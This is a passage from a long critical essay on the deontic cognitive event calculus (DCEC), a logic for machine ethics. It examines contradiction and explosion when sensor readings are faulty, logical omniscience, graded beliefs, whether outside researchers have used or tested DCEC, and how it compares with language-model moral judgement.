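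System E handles the puzzle by ranking four worlds. In the best, Jones operates and tells the patient. In the second best, he does neither. The two worlds where he does only one come last. All of Chisholm's statements are true in this model if the second-best world is the actual one. It also follows in System E that, ideally, Jones ought to tell the patient, and this does not conflict with his duty to keep quiet given that he will not operate.

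Benzmüller and colleagues ran a similar test on data-protection law. In their example, a company must process personal data lawfully, erase data that it has processed unlawfully, and keep lawfully processed data that a contract covers. The company has processed some data unlawfully. When they encoded this in standard deontic logic, their prover found a contradiction within a few milliseconds, from which it could also prove an obligation to kill Mary, a person in the example. The encoding in system E did not have this problem.

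Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are therefore right that a two-place "ought" blocks the classic argument. But system E blocks it while still deriving new duties from old ones, whereas DCEC blocks it mainly because it derives no duties at all. Even that does not work when the violator knows the duty.

### Does the agent still know everything?

The 2017 rules R_K and R_B reintroduce logical omniscience by closing knowledge and belief under proof. An agent now knows or believes everything that DCEC can prove from what it already knows or believes, respectively.

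The room built by Peveler and colleagues, which tracks its occupants' beliefs and corrects outdated ones, uses these closure rules. If an occupant has all the facts needed to work out that a plan will fail but has not put them together, under the rules he already counts as believing it will fail. A room that speaks up only when someone lacks a belief would therefore not warn him.

The rules also distort judgments of blame. In a version of double effect that Govindarajulu and colleagues describe, an action is permissible only if the agent believes that nothing forbids it and that it does enough good. A doctor might know every relevant fact about two drugs but overlook a dangerous interaction that follows from them. Under the calculus, the doctor believes that the interaction exists, so an honest oversight looks like knowingly causing harm.

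Under the milder 2014 rules, an agent that believes φ and believes φ → ψ also believes ψ, so an implication that has never occurred to the agent adds nothing to its beliefs. But a table headed 2019 in the slides by Bringsjord and Giancola requires only that φ → ψ be *true*. In the false-belief task, Sally believes that the object is in the old place, but it is in the new one. Since "it is in the new place" is true, the ordinary "if" makes "if it is in the old place, it is in the new place" true as well. Sally would therefore believe that the object is in the new place, and the calculus would fail the test for which the group designed its predecessor. Bringsjord and Giancola presumably meant an implication that someone has proved.

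The logicists have an advantage here. Omniscience is built into basic possible-worlds semantics, and avoiding it takes extra machinery, such as worlds where logic itself fails. In a cognitive calculus, omniscience comes from particular rules, and the RAIR Lab presents the closure rule for knowledge as one that designers might include. They could replace it with a rule that limits the length of an agent's proofs. The 2017 paper mentions dialects that restrict how deeply operators can nest, but an agent could still draw endless conclusions about drugs under that restriction.

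### One calculus or several?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe DCEC as one member of an extensible family, and variety is normal in a research programme. The RAIR Lab's *the deontic cognitive event calculus dcec* lists a further extension in development, with operators for necessity and possibility and a nine-valued logic for the strength of beliefs.

The variety is a particular problem for people who hold that rules fix meaning. On their view, changing the rules for O changes what "ought" means, even though the letter stays the same. If a saboteur convinces a robot that it ought to switch off a patient's ventilator, no intention follows under the 2017 rule R14, because the robot has no such duty, but under the 2019 rule I_O the robot adopts the goal.

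The versions also differ in how they handle self-knowledge. The 2014 rules have a special symbol for oneself, so R14 applies only if the robot believes that it itself has the duty. The 2017 version of R14 uses the agent's ordinary name. A robot that reads "unit 7 ought to treat the Marine", without realising that it is unit 7, would therefore acquire the intention under the 2017 rule but not under the 2014 one. The fragment of DCEC that Govindarajulu and colleagues used in 2019 could not express beliefs about oneself as oneself either, although they held that a logic of ethics needs to express such beliefs.

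A hospital would therefore have to specify which version its robot uses, and a proof from one version would have to be checked before anyone used it in another. Logicians who work with models have less of this problem, because they can compare two sets of rules against the same models.

### Proving that the machinery matches the meaning

LogiKEy, the framework of Benzmüller and colleagues, includes that comparison in its method. The user chooses a logic and a semantics for it, then writes the semantics directly into higher-order logic, which takes about 30 lines for system E. In this encoding, "ψ is obligatory given φ" means that ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds, which are those at least as good as every other world where φ holds. Provers and model finders test the encoding. People must then prove that it is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly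 when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

System E has such a proof. Xavier Parent, one of LogiKEy's designers, also proved that E's rules derive exactly the formulas that are true in all its models, settling a question Åqvist had left open. Comparable work on DCEC would probably have exposed the misprint in R10 and the trouble with R15. It would not have caught the misplaced "not" in F1, because that error is in the description of a moral doctrine rather than in the underlying logic. Benzmüller and colleagues warn that a faithfulness proof on paper does not guarantee that the program is free of bugs.

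### The best logicist reply

A logicist can answer that models leave the same problem. Someone has to rank the worlds in system E, just as someone has to write DCEC's rules, and facts about the worlds don't show which ranking is morally correct. The models also produce unwanted theorems. In system E, φ is always obligatory given φ, because φ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. So given that Jones lets the patient die, he ought to let the patient die. A robot applies rules without ever inspecting a possible world, and people can judge it by the conclusions it draws.

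Like DCEC, input/output logic does without possible worlds. It treats norms as rules of the form "if a then b" and gives "ought" its meaning through procedures that turn facts into duties. Benzmüller and colleagues found it harder to encode than system E, but its lack of possible worlds is no reason to call it meaningless.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that a formula without possible worlds has no meaning. It does not answer the tonk objection, because Belnap's test and harmony belong to the proof-theoretic tradition and don't involve possible worlds. DCEC's designers could meet those demands within that tradition by proving that their modal rules are consistent and that each new operator is conservative, but they would first have to give up or weaken R13. Doing so would make little difference in the trolley cases, where the agent's intention is that two people survive, and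 no verdict depends on using an intention to infer that an action takes place.

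## What happens when a robot's information is wrong or incomplete?

DCEC can reach wrong verdicts if its premises are false or incomplete, and a robot gets many of its premises from sensors and from what people tell it. The first pedestrian killed by an autonomous car died after the car failed to recognise a person and stop in time. *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) blames this failure on several grave design errors. Better moral reasoning would have done little to prevent the death, because the car did not register that a person was in its path.

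DCEC is brittle, meaning that a small error in its premises, such as a single bad sensor reading, can cause a large error in its verdict.

### One faulty reading

Suppose a robot drives a maintenance vehicle along a railway. At time 1 its camera wrongly reports that the track ahead is clear. At time 2 a slower radar unit delivers its own reading, which is that the track was *not* clear at time 1. An engineer enters both readings under P, the operator for "perceives". If clear₁ means "the track is clear at time 1", the 2017 rules give:

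1. P(robot, 1, clear₁), the camera's reading.
2. K(robot, 1, clear₁), because perception gives knowledge (R1).
3. clear₁, because knowledge implies truth (R4).
4. P(robot, 2, ¬clear₁), the radar's reading.
5. K(robot, 2, ¬clear₁), by R1.
6. ¬clear₁, by R4.

Steps 3 and 6 contradict each other only because both readings concern the same moment. If the radar had shown an obstacle at time 2 instead, someone might have stepped onto the track in the meantime, and the event calculus can represent that change.

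In classical logic, every formula follows from a contradiction. Let X be any formula. Step 3 implies "clear₁ or X", since an "or" statement is true whenever one side is. Step 6 rules out clear₁, so X follows. X could be a duty to accelerate or a duty not to. Logicians call this explosion, and it is how the prover in Benzmüller and colleagues' data-protection test derived an obligation to kill Mary.

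The robot's next action depends on how its designers turn proofs into permissions. Under the 2006 rule, which requires only a proof that an action is permitted, the robot may now do anything, including drive into the obstacle. The 2017 conditions for double effect instead rule out any action with a bad effect, because contradictory premises also prove that the agent intends every bad effect, and the action then fails F3b. If braking hard would bruise a worker on board, the robot may not brake hard.

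A prover might not find a contradiction in the robot's premises, but engineers can't rely on that. SNARK, the first-order prover inside ShadowProver, proves a formula by adding its negation to the premises and searching for a contradiction. If the premises already contain one, SNARK can report that it has proved any formula. Checking the premises for contradictions first would catch many of these cases, but not all.

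### Storing the readings as beliefs

A more careful engineer would enter the readings under B, for "believes". Beliefs can be false, so no rule derives clear₁ from the robot's belief in it. The robot would then believe clear₁ at time 1 and ¬clear₁ at time 2.

R_B carries beliefs forward, so at time 2 the robot believes both that the track is clear (clear₁) and that it is blocked. R_B also makes the robot believe whatever its beliefs prove, and a contradiction proves every statement. The robot therefore believes everything, including that there is a fire on board and that it has a duty to ram the next station.

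The intention rule, R14, stops some of this from affecting the robot's actions, because it requires a real duty as well as a believed one. The premises create no real duty to ram the station, so no intention to ram it follows.

But the robot only has to believe that the duty's condition holds, and this robot believes that every condition holds. Suppose it has two sensible duties: to proceed at time 3 if the track was clear at time 1, and to brake at time 3 if it was not. By R14, it intends to do both. If it has a duty to open the doors in a fire, it intends to do that too.

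The problem then extends from the robot's beliefs to the facts. R13, with R1 and R4, turns intended actions into actual ones, as it did for Chisholm's surgeon, so it follows that the robot both proceeds and brakes at time 3. If the premises include the obvious fact that it can't do both, they now contradict each other outside the belief operator. Every duty can then be proved real, including the duty to ram the station, and R14 no longer blocks anything.

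Without R13, the contradiction would stay among the robot's beliefs, but the robot would still have two incompatible intentions and no rule for choosing between them. It needs a way to give up a belief. In the best-known theory of belief revision, published by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson in 1985, an agent accepts the new information and gives up just enough of its old beliefs to stay consistent. The 2017 rules include no such procedure. DCEC's reasoning about events is non-monotonic, but R_B still carries the agent's old beliefs forward.

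Adding such a theory would prevent the explosion, but it would not ensure that the robot's beliefs were true. If the camera had been correct and the radar faulty, accepting the newest reading would have replaced a true belief with a false one. Someone would still have to decide which sensors to trust more.

### Facts that nobody supplied

A robot can also fail when all its premises are true but an important one is missing. This is related to the frame problem, which was originally how to state everything an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate axiom for each fact. The trolley cases include axioms for the original problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a broader version, which is how to work out which of an action's countless consequences matter.

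In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs describes a robot in a room with towers of coloured soda cans. Its only moral rule is that it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, so the robot correctly refuses the command "knock down the red tower". But when the operator steers it to face the tower and says "go straight", the robot drives through it, because it has no premise linking forward motion to falling cans.

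That premise is easy to add, but it doesn't cover a red tower hidden behind another tower, or a neighbouring tower that topples into the red one. If the robot can also throw objects or repaint towers, there are many more cases to cover. But if it has a rule for every case, it may spend so long checking for possible tricks that it can't do its job.

The operator can also lie. Briggs describes a series of improved robots, each of which fixes the fault in the one before:

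- A robot that believes whatever it hears knocks down the red tower after the operator says that its sensor is broken and the tower is really green.
- A robot that trusts its sensors over the operator sees through this, but falls for the claim that the owner has given the tower away.
- A robot that stops believing anyone who gives an unethical order is harder to fool. It also becomes useless to an honest person who merely forgot which tower was which.

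Briggs concludes that the robot must work out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will destroy the tower, and wants it carried out anyway. The cases are invented and were not tested with real operators, but a sensible programmer could easily introduce each robot's fault.

DCEC is better suited to this problem than most rule-based systems because it can represent what the operator knows and desires. It also avoids the first robot's mistake. Under schema R12, a hearer who is told something comes to believe only that the *speaker* believes it. The robot would therefore not conclude that the tower is green.

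R12 assumes that speakers are sincere, so it can mislead a robot about liars. If the operator lies that the tower is green, the robot concludes that the operator believes this. The operator then appears to have made an honest mistake, and a robot looking for bad intentions would find none. If the robot also has good evidence that the operator knows the tower is red, it believes both that the operator thinks the tower is green and that the operator does not. R_B then makes it believe everything, so a lie that the robot detects could make all its beliefs useless.

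### Risks and chances

Many of a robot's premises are only likely to be true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their 2017 account of double effect is "devoid of any mechanisms for handling uncertainty".

Suppose a painkiller kills one patient in 10,000. Condition F2 adds up utilities but doesn't account for probabilities, so the person writing the premises must say either that the drug causes death or that it doesn't. F2 will probably rule out a useful drug if they say it does, and the moral calculation leaves out the risk if they say it doesn't.

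Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that an agent's intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived probability of success. They point out that most people would love to win a million dollars but do not intend to, because they know their chances are very poor. R14 ignores both factors, so a robot with a recognised duty to rescue someone will intend the rescue even if it has almost no chance of reaching them. R13 then lets the prover conclude that the rescue takes place.

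### Keeping "perceives" for true readings

One defence of the original rules is that "perceives" was meant to cover only true perception. In ordinary English, nobody can see that the track is clear if it is blocked. If so, R1 and R4 are correct, and the engineer made the mistake by entering a faulty reading under P.

This answers the objection that the rules are false, but it makes them hard to use. The robot cannot tell whether a camera reading is true from the reading alone. Some other part of the system must decide which readings count as perceptions, and a proof's guarantee is only as good as that decision.

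Bringsjord and colleagues accept this division of labour in their 2021 paper on the hospital bombing. They say logical reasoning begins only after something has turned sensor data into formulas, and they call this earlier stage "outside our forte". They also admit to taking liberties by assuming that their robots could perceive well enough. Logicians can reasonably leave computer vision to others, but a hospital buying the robot would need a guarantee that covers both stages.

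The defence also does not help with R13. If the robot intends to brake at time 3 and the brakes fail, R13 still implies that it perceived itself braking. The premises then imply that it braked, so a correct report of the failure contradicts them. The false perception comes from the calculus's own rule, not from a faulty sensor.

### Beliefs with strengths

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed a remedy a few months after admitting that their account could not handle uncertainty. *Strength Factors* (2017) assigns each belief a strength level, using a scale from Roderick Chisholm's epistemology.

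| Level | Name | When an agent's belief reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Withholding judgement is no more reasonable than believing |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | Believing is more reasonable than believing the opposite |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing is more reasonable than withholding judgement |
| 4 | Evident | Level 3 holds, and only certainties are more reasonable to believe |
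| 5 | Certain | Level 3 holds, and nothing is more reasonable to believe |

Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it by comparing probabilities where these are available, and otherwise by comparing how easily each statement can be proved. If the premises don't prove both statements, the more reasonable one is whichever needs the smaller change to the premises. For example, a detective knows that Alice owned a gun on Monday and that whoever owned it on Thursday committed a murder. The detective can conclude that Alice did it by assuming only that she kept the gun, while concluding that Bob did it requires a more complicated assumption, such as a sale. There is therefore some presumption that Alice is guilty.

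A conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise, and an agent may combine beliefs only if their levels of strength are at most two apart. This limit is meant to solve a puzzle about a lottery with a trillion tickets. An agent is certain (level 5) that some ticket will win. It also believes, at level 2, that each individual ticket will lose, and so believes at level 2 that they will all lose. Because levels 5 and 2 are three apart, the agent can't combine the two beliefs to derive a contradiction.

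The solution conflicts with the same paper's theorem that an agent who holds a belief at one level also holds it at every lower level. The agent is certain that some ticket will win, so it also believes this at level 2. Its beliefs at level 2 are then contradictory, and because nothing prevents it from combining them, it believes everything at that level.

Strength factors don't help the railway robot either, because the rule for perception makes every perceived statement certain. The camera and the radar produce contradictory beliefs at level 5, and any statement follows from these, as before. The paper requires agents' beliefs to be consistent, but it offers no procedure for restoring consistency after a bad reading.

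The weakest-premise rule can also overstate confidence in the conclusions of long proofs. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent readings, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is about 0.6%, yet the rule gives the conclusion the same strength as a single reading. A robot could therefore combine many reasonable assumptions and reach an almost certainly false conclusion without becoming any less confident.

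### Weighing conflicting reports

In the 2021 hospital scenario, Bringsjord and colleagues compare reports that arrive one at a time from several machines. An AI called the adjudicator advises the soldiers and must judge whether bombing the building would do enough good to satisfy double effect.

| Time | Report | What it implies about bombing | Strength of the adjudicator's belief that bombing fails the test |
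|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-altitude drone: nobody is inside | Fails the test | 3 |
| 2 | Faulty low-altitude drone: someone is both inside and not inside | No opinion | 2 |
| 3 | Radar: two people are assembling a weapon | Passes the test | 1 |
| 4 | Repaired low-altitude drone: they are civilians with a car engine | Fails the test | 3 |

This clearly improves on the 2017 rules. The adjudicator's confidence can fall as well as rise, and the faulty drone's contradiction does not affect everything else. The adjudicator can record what each machine believes without having to share those beliefs.

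The published rules alone do not explain how the adjudicator treats the contradictory report as "no opinion". Under their closure rule, a drone that believes a contradiction also believes everything else. The adjudicator relies on background information to treat the report as "no opinion", so someone decided in advance how to handle such a report. According to the paper, only part of the reasoning had been implemented.

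The strengths come from comparing how many machines hold each opinion. The results in the table fit a simple count: a belief reaches level 2 if more machines hold it than hold the opposite, and level 3 if it also has more supporters than there are machines with no opinion. (The 2021 paper describes these two levels the other way round, but that order does not produce its own results.)

Counting the reports for and against the bombing gives the right answer here partly by luck. The high-altitude drone wrongly reported that the building was empty. Its report counts against the bombing because an empty building contains no attackers, while the repaired drone's report counts against it because the building contains civilians. If the high-altitude drone had correctly reported that it could not tell, the count would have been one for the bombing, one against and one undecided. The mistaken report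 created the majority for sparing the civilians, and in another case a mistake could as easily create a majority for bombing them.

The same feature weakens the group's answer to an objection based on Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that their machines supply arguments as well as opinions, and that the adjudicator judges the strength of those arguments. That would be a good reason to think the theorem does not apply, but the definition they use in the scenario depends only on who believes what.

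### Fog, dust and illusions

The group's most thorough response is a 2024 paper. Bringsjord and colleagues, in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, acknowledge that what an agent perceives may be an illusion. They extend DCEC with beliefs on an 11-point scale from −5 to 5 and add four rules:

- Perceiving something gives a belief of strength 4. Certainty, at 5, is for mathematics.
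- Hearing something from another agent gives a belief of strength 1, "more likely than not".
- A belief persists unless the premises prove that the agent no longer holds it.
- An agent may combine beliefs only if they are consistent with one another, and the conclusion is as strong as the weakest of them.

These rules deal with several of the earlier failures. An agent with contradictory beliefs can no longer prove every statement, and it can drop an old belief. A robot would also trust its own observation that the tower is red over an operator's claim that it is green. But it would still weakly believe the lie that the owner had given the tower away, since no sensor reading contradicts it.

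The paper tests how a robot called PERI.2 handles missing information in a puzzle, where it must place nine coloured shapes on a three-by-three board. Each clue narrows down where a shape can go. With all the clues visible, PERI.2 proves where the blue square belongs and puts it there. When a fog machine hides three clues, PERI.2 finds no proof and can't solve the puzzle. This is the right response here because waiting does no harm in a puzzle.

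Another test places the suspicious building in a simulated grid world with a dust storm. The high-altitude drone detects only the building, so the adjudicator stays neutral about whether there is a threat. This corrects a mistake in the 2021 version, which treated seeing nobody as evidence that nobody was there. Dust then blocks the low-altitude drone's camera, and the adjudicator remains neutral. When the radar detects two men around a device, the adjudicator rates a threat as more likely than not. After the dust clears, the camera shows that the device is a car engine, and the adjudicator rates a threat as unlikely.

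The adjudicator favors the camera over the radar because its background knowledge ranks the camera higher. This is more sensible than a majority vote, but people wrote the ranking for this situation. If someone had hidden a bomb inside the engine, the camera would have been the misleading sensor. The authors correctly say that their agents' inferences are formally verified. This is useful, but verified steps still led the adjudicator to suspect a threat from a car engine.

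A more basic problem is that the new rules are added to DCEC without replacing the old ones. The paper's list still includes the rules that perception gives knowledge and that knowledge implies truth. The railway robot can now derive a cautious belief of strength 4 from the camera's reading, but it can also still derive that the track is clear. The radar's reading contradicts this, so any conclusion at all still follows from the premises. To prevent that, an engineer would have to remove the old perception rule and keep only the graded one.

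If someone does so, the robot believes at strength 4 both that the track was clear and that it was not. It can't combine these beliefs, so it can't use the contradiction to derive any statement whatsoever. But the intention rule in the 2024 list is unchanged and doesn't specify how strong a belief must be. If strength 4 is enough, the robot again intends both to proceed and to brake, and R13 again produces a contradiction about what happens. The paper prints only some of the new rules and refers readers to Giancola's 2023 dissertation for the rest, so the full calculus may handle this better.

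How strongly a robot must believe something before acting on it should depend on what is at stake. A robot should brake on a slight suspicion that someone is on the track, but should need overwhelming evidence before bombing a building. Probabilities make this easy to express, because a designer can multiply the chance of each outcome by how bad it would be. An 11-point scale of likelihood is too coarse for that, since a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million risk of death may both count as very unlikely.

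Bringsjord and colleagues object that people rarely use probabilities and often misuse them. That is a good reason for a robot to explain itself in words such as "more likely than not", but the robot could still calculate with numbers. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025), which comes from outside the group, cites a model of common-sense moral judgement by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues as evidence that probabilistic reasoning is useful in ethics. It also says that combining sophisticated ethical theories with learning in a single architecture is an open challenge.

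## Has anyone outside the founding group used or tested it?

Outside researchers have cited DCEC and borrowed ideas from it, but there is little public evidence that they have run its software. Four surveys of machine ethics report no independent reproduction of its results.

Citing the calculus shows that someone has heard of it, borrowing from it shows that someone found its ideas useful, and running ShadowProver on new problems could expose bugs. Reproducing a result from the printed formulas, without the group's own code, would be the most informative because it would show whether the formulas match the program. Anyone who programmed the 2017 double-effect conditions exactly as printed would soon notice the misplaced "not" in F1.

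### Citations

A search for the calculus's name on the preprint server arXiv finds six papers, each co-written by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu or both. Four are the papers on double effect, counterfactuals, virtue and the belief-tracking room. The other two are *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019), about agents that learn by reasoning, and *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018), about a distributed form of AI.

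Several of their co-authors also belonged to the lab. Rikhiya Ghosh, who worked on the virtue-ethics proposal, is the contact person on the RAIR Lab's page about DCEC. The same page links one of its tools to Joshua Taylor's doctoral dissertation, and Taylor co-wrote a 2012 paper with Bringsjord on robots that follow divine commands. Giancola's work on graded beliefs was also a doctoral dissertation.

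People outside the group cite the calculus. LogiKEy's designers mention it, although they built their framework on other logics. The group's work also appears in four surveys: *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik 2018), *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues 2020), *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur 2020) and *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues 2025).

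| Survey | What it covers of the group's work | What it reports about evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and Slavkovik | DCEC, as one of six systems | Even systems with correct reasoning may need "sanity" checks |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | The 2017 double-effect paper and the 2012 divine-command paper, among 48 machines | Over half of the papers have no evaluation or only an informal one |
| Nallur | The 2006 proposal, but nothing by the group in a detailed comparison of ten systems | There are no generally accepted test cases, so most teams use dilemmas |
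| Zhong and colleagues | DCEC as a way to formalise double effect and virtue ethics | Nearly half of the papers that start from ethical theories or rules have no evaluation |

Dennis and Slavkovik give the most favourable assessment. They write that DCEC's automated proofs can count as correct, provided that the concepts people supply capture the values of the community the system serves. They contrast this with the "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, whose ad hoc reasoning offers no such assurance. They add that the correctness of DCEC's proofs is harder to rely on when the formulas are complex.

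Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the evaluation in the double-effect paper as "logical proof", which makes it sound stronger than it is. They define the category as a proof that a system does what it should, given certain premises, and note that it assumes a correct and widely accepted specification. No such specification exists for trolley problems. The founding group wrote the formulas, ran its own prover on them and reported the verdicts.

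The same survey describes machine ethics as separate clusters whose members confirm one another's assumptions and rarely communicate with other clusters. It cites the double-effect paper as an example from the cluster that translates ethical theories into logic. Nallur's survey may be an example of this lack of communication, since it appeared three years after the double-effect paper but discusses only the 2006 proposal, which predates DCEC.

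### Borrowed ideas

The clearest case of borrowing is *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context* (2020), in which Vacura, at the University of Economics in Prague, names DCEC as an inspiration. The paper presents an ontology, a structured vocabulary that software can use to store facts and reason about them. The ontology has separate parts for events, for knowledge and belief, for desires and intentions, and for duties and prohibitions. In a case study, it supports the navigation of an autonomous vehicle. The arXiv search does not return this paper, so that search cannot show that DCEC has no outside users.

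Vacura also required that software still be able to reason when agents' beliefs conflict. For example, a human driver might signal a right turn and then start to turn left. The ontology therefore keeps the contents of mental states in graphs separate from the main record of events.

Vacura wrote the ontology in OWL, a standard web language with its own reasoning software, so the case study did not test DCEC's inference rules or ShadowProver. It does suggest that someone outside the group found DCEC's selection of concepts useful for a practical problem.

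The Navy grant brought the group into contact with researchers at Tufts and Brown, who seem to have influenced the group more than it influenced them. Bertram Malle of Brown and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts studied how people judge robots in trolley cases and found that people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu later adapted these scenarios for their own example. In 2017, Malle, Scheutz and a colleague published work on ways to give robots social norms. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that this work drew on deontic logic, but they do not connect it with DCEC.

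### The software

The group has made its code public, which is unusual in this field. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, the double-effect paper is one of a handful that fully meet the standard for providing code. Several of the lab's other tools are unfinished or of uncertain status.

| Tool | Purpose | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowProver | Proves DCEC formulas | Available; the lab archived one of its copies on 11 October 2023 and links to another as current |
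| Talos | A second prover | Available, with no official releases |
| ShadowAdjudicator | Generates and weighs arguments between AI agents | Available; its description refers to a dissertation due in May 2023 |
| Parser for ordinary English | Turns sentences into formulas | "Coming soon" |
| Dataset | Pairs English sentences with formulas | "In development" |
| Uncertainty Ensemble | Handles degrees of belief | "In development" |
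| DPLs | Proof tools based on an earlier system, Athena | "In development" |

The last four labels come from a page whose newest listed publication is from June 2014, so they are probably weak evidence of the lab's present plans. Some of the work continued in another form. For instance, *ShadowAdjudicator* handles uncertain beliefs, using ShadowProver in the background.

The archived copy of ShadowProver is also still in use, because ShadowAdjudicator depends on it. The RAIR Lab says this copy can run in a container, a package that includes the other software a program needs. Outsiders therefore shouldn't need to install an old version of Java.

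There is very little data on how many people use the calculus or its software. An undated copy of the page for RAIR Lab's *Talos* on GitHub, a code-sharing site, shows no stars (public bookmarks) and three watchers. These figures suggest little interest in Talos, but they don't rule out private use, since people can download code without starring it. They also don't cover ShadowProver.

### Independent tests

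Hardly any system in this literature has had a fully independent test. One of the closest cases is a robot designed by Alan Winfield and colleagues, which simulates the results of its actions so that it can stop a person from falling into a hole. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later built a simplified model of it on a five-by-five grid. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, to calculate how often the robot would succeed. The results differed greatly from those of the physical experiments, which Dennis and Slavkovik attribute largely to differences between the modelled environment and the real one. Winfield took part in both studies, so this was not independent replication, but the second method still revealed something the first had not.

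Outsiders have tested Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations, much more freely than DCEC. Zhong and colleagues describe how other researchers published critiques of Delphi while members of the public tried it out. People found inconsistent and offensive answers, and learned that they could change a verdict by rewording the question. Delphi has probably received more outside scrutiny largely because testing it takes one English sentence, whereas testing DCEC on a new case means writing dozens of formulas.

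Bringsjord and Govindarajulu discussed validation with two outside researchers in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023). The founders maintain that artificial moral agents already exist, and cite their double-effect work as an example. They also imagine a freight yard where a robot diverts a runaway train, destroying one robot to save five. They see no reason, apart from a shortage of money and talent, why governments should not require such systems from AI companies in transport.

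Dennis objects that a system can reason correctly from a bad description of the situation. For example, a smart home should turn on the lights during an evacuation at night, but this uses electricity. If someone has encoded the use of electricity as an intended harm, the doctrine of double effect forbids turning on the lights, so the system could leave the family in the dark even though its proof is valid.

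Nallur and Dennis both doubt that artificial moral agents exist yet. All four nevertheless agree that testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after deployment are currently essential. The 2017 trolley experiment included a little testing but no consultation or monitoring, which is acceptable for a demonstration but weak support for a legal requirement.

### How much does this matter?

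A logic's soundness doesn't depend on how many people use it, but its mistakes last longer when it has few users. The misprint in R10 lasted from at least 2014 to 2017. An outsider who tried to program the printed rules would have had a good chance of noticing it. The group's own programs may well use the correct rule, in which case running them would not reveal the misprint.

Logicists can fairly reply that specialised logics usually have small communities. Lyon and van Berkel's search procedure for deontic STIT logics, for example, had no implementation when they published it. But people in a small community can still check one another's work, as Xavier Parent did when he settled a question that Åqvist had left open about system E. Nobody outside the group seems to have investigated the similar question of whether ShadowProver finds every proof.

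Other researchers have had somewhat more contact with HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a rival toolset. It models an action and its consequences as a causal network, then checks whether a chosen ethical principle, such as double effect, permits the action. Dennis and Fisher worked with two of HERA's builders on a 2018 paper about smart homes and a 2021 paper about verifying machine ethics in changing contexts.

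The surveys disagree about how well HERA's builders have tested it. Nallur records evaluations with users and in simulations, while Tolmeijer and colleagues found no evaluation in the 2017 paper they examined. HERA therefore has only a modest advantage over DCEC, since papers written jointly with a system's builders are not independent replications either.

Because both toolsets implement double effect, outsiders could run them on the same dilemmas. Zhong and colleagues point to an open collection of dilemmas that Bjørgen and others published in 2018 for such comparisons. If people outside both teams wrote the formulas, a difference in verdicts would mean either a mistake or a disagreement about what counts as an intention or a means. Matching verdicts on trolley problems would be weaker evidence, because both teams built their systems with such cases in mind.

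## Do learned systems make the calculus obsolete?

The language models that followed Delphi are learned systems, meaning their behaviour comes mainly from training on data. They accept a moral question about a hospital ward or a battlefield in whatever words the user chooses. If their answers are good enough, few people will pay logicians to encode each case by hand.

### Moral judgement without formulas

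In *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, Goertzel (2023) reported that models such as GPT-4 could predict from a short description of an action whether people would think it good. He concluded that ethical reasoning was not one of the harder problems in AI.

Newer models can also propose options that nobody listed. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores humans and three models from 0 to 100 on 14 ethical criteria, such as honesty and long-term utility. Humans averaged 74.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 83.1, Qwen 3.5 84.4 and GPT-5 89.2. GPT-5 beat the human average on all 14 criteria, with one of its largest leads on practical wisdom (79 against 59). DCEC's double-effect conditions can rule out pushing a man in front of a trolley, but they can't generate an alternative.

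Developers also steer their models with written principles. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Anthropic trained its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles guides training. That list resembles the ethical code that Bringsjord's group, in 2006, wanted human overseers to choose. But training makes a model more likely to follow its principles, whereas the 2006 robot could act only on a proof.

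Different companies' models also have similar priorities. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) collected 29,134 blind choices between pairs of options from ten models by nine providers. Acts involving authority had the highest average rating in eight models and acts involving loyalty in the other two, while acts involving sanctity came last in all ten. The gaps were small. If the ratings follow the standard Elo formula from chess, the top category would be chosen over the bottom one only about 57% of the time. The agreement between models makes them more predictable, but it may come from similar training data, so it is weak evidence that their priorities are right.

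### How steady are the verdicts?

A prover given the same formulas and enough time reaches the same verdict on every run, but a language model can change its answer when the wording changes. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tried to measure how often this leads to conflicting moral judgements.

The researchers wrote four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Each scenario came with three prompts that appealed to duty, three to outcomes and three to character. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts. AI agents and human annotators turned the answers into formulas of modal logic, and the researchers compared each model's answers to prompts of the same kind, which gave nine pairs of answers for each scenario and kind of prompt.

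| Scenario | Conflicting pairs, duty prompts | Conflicting pairs, outcome prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to the woman with dementia | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Dividing a library budget | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
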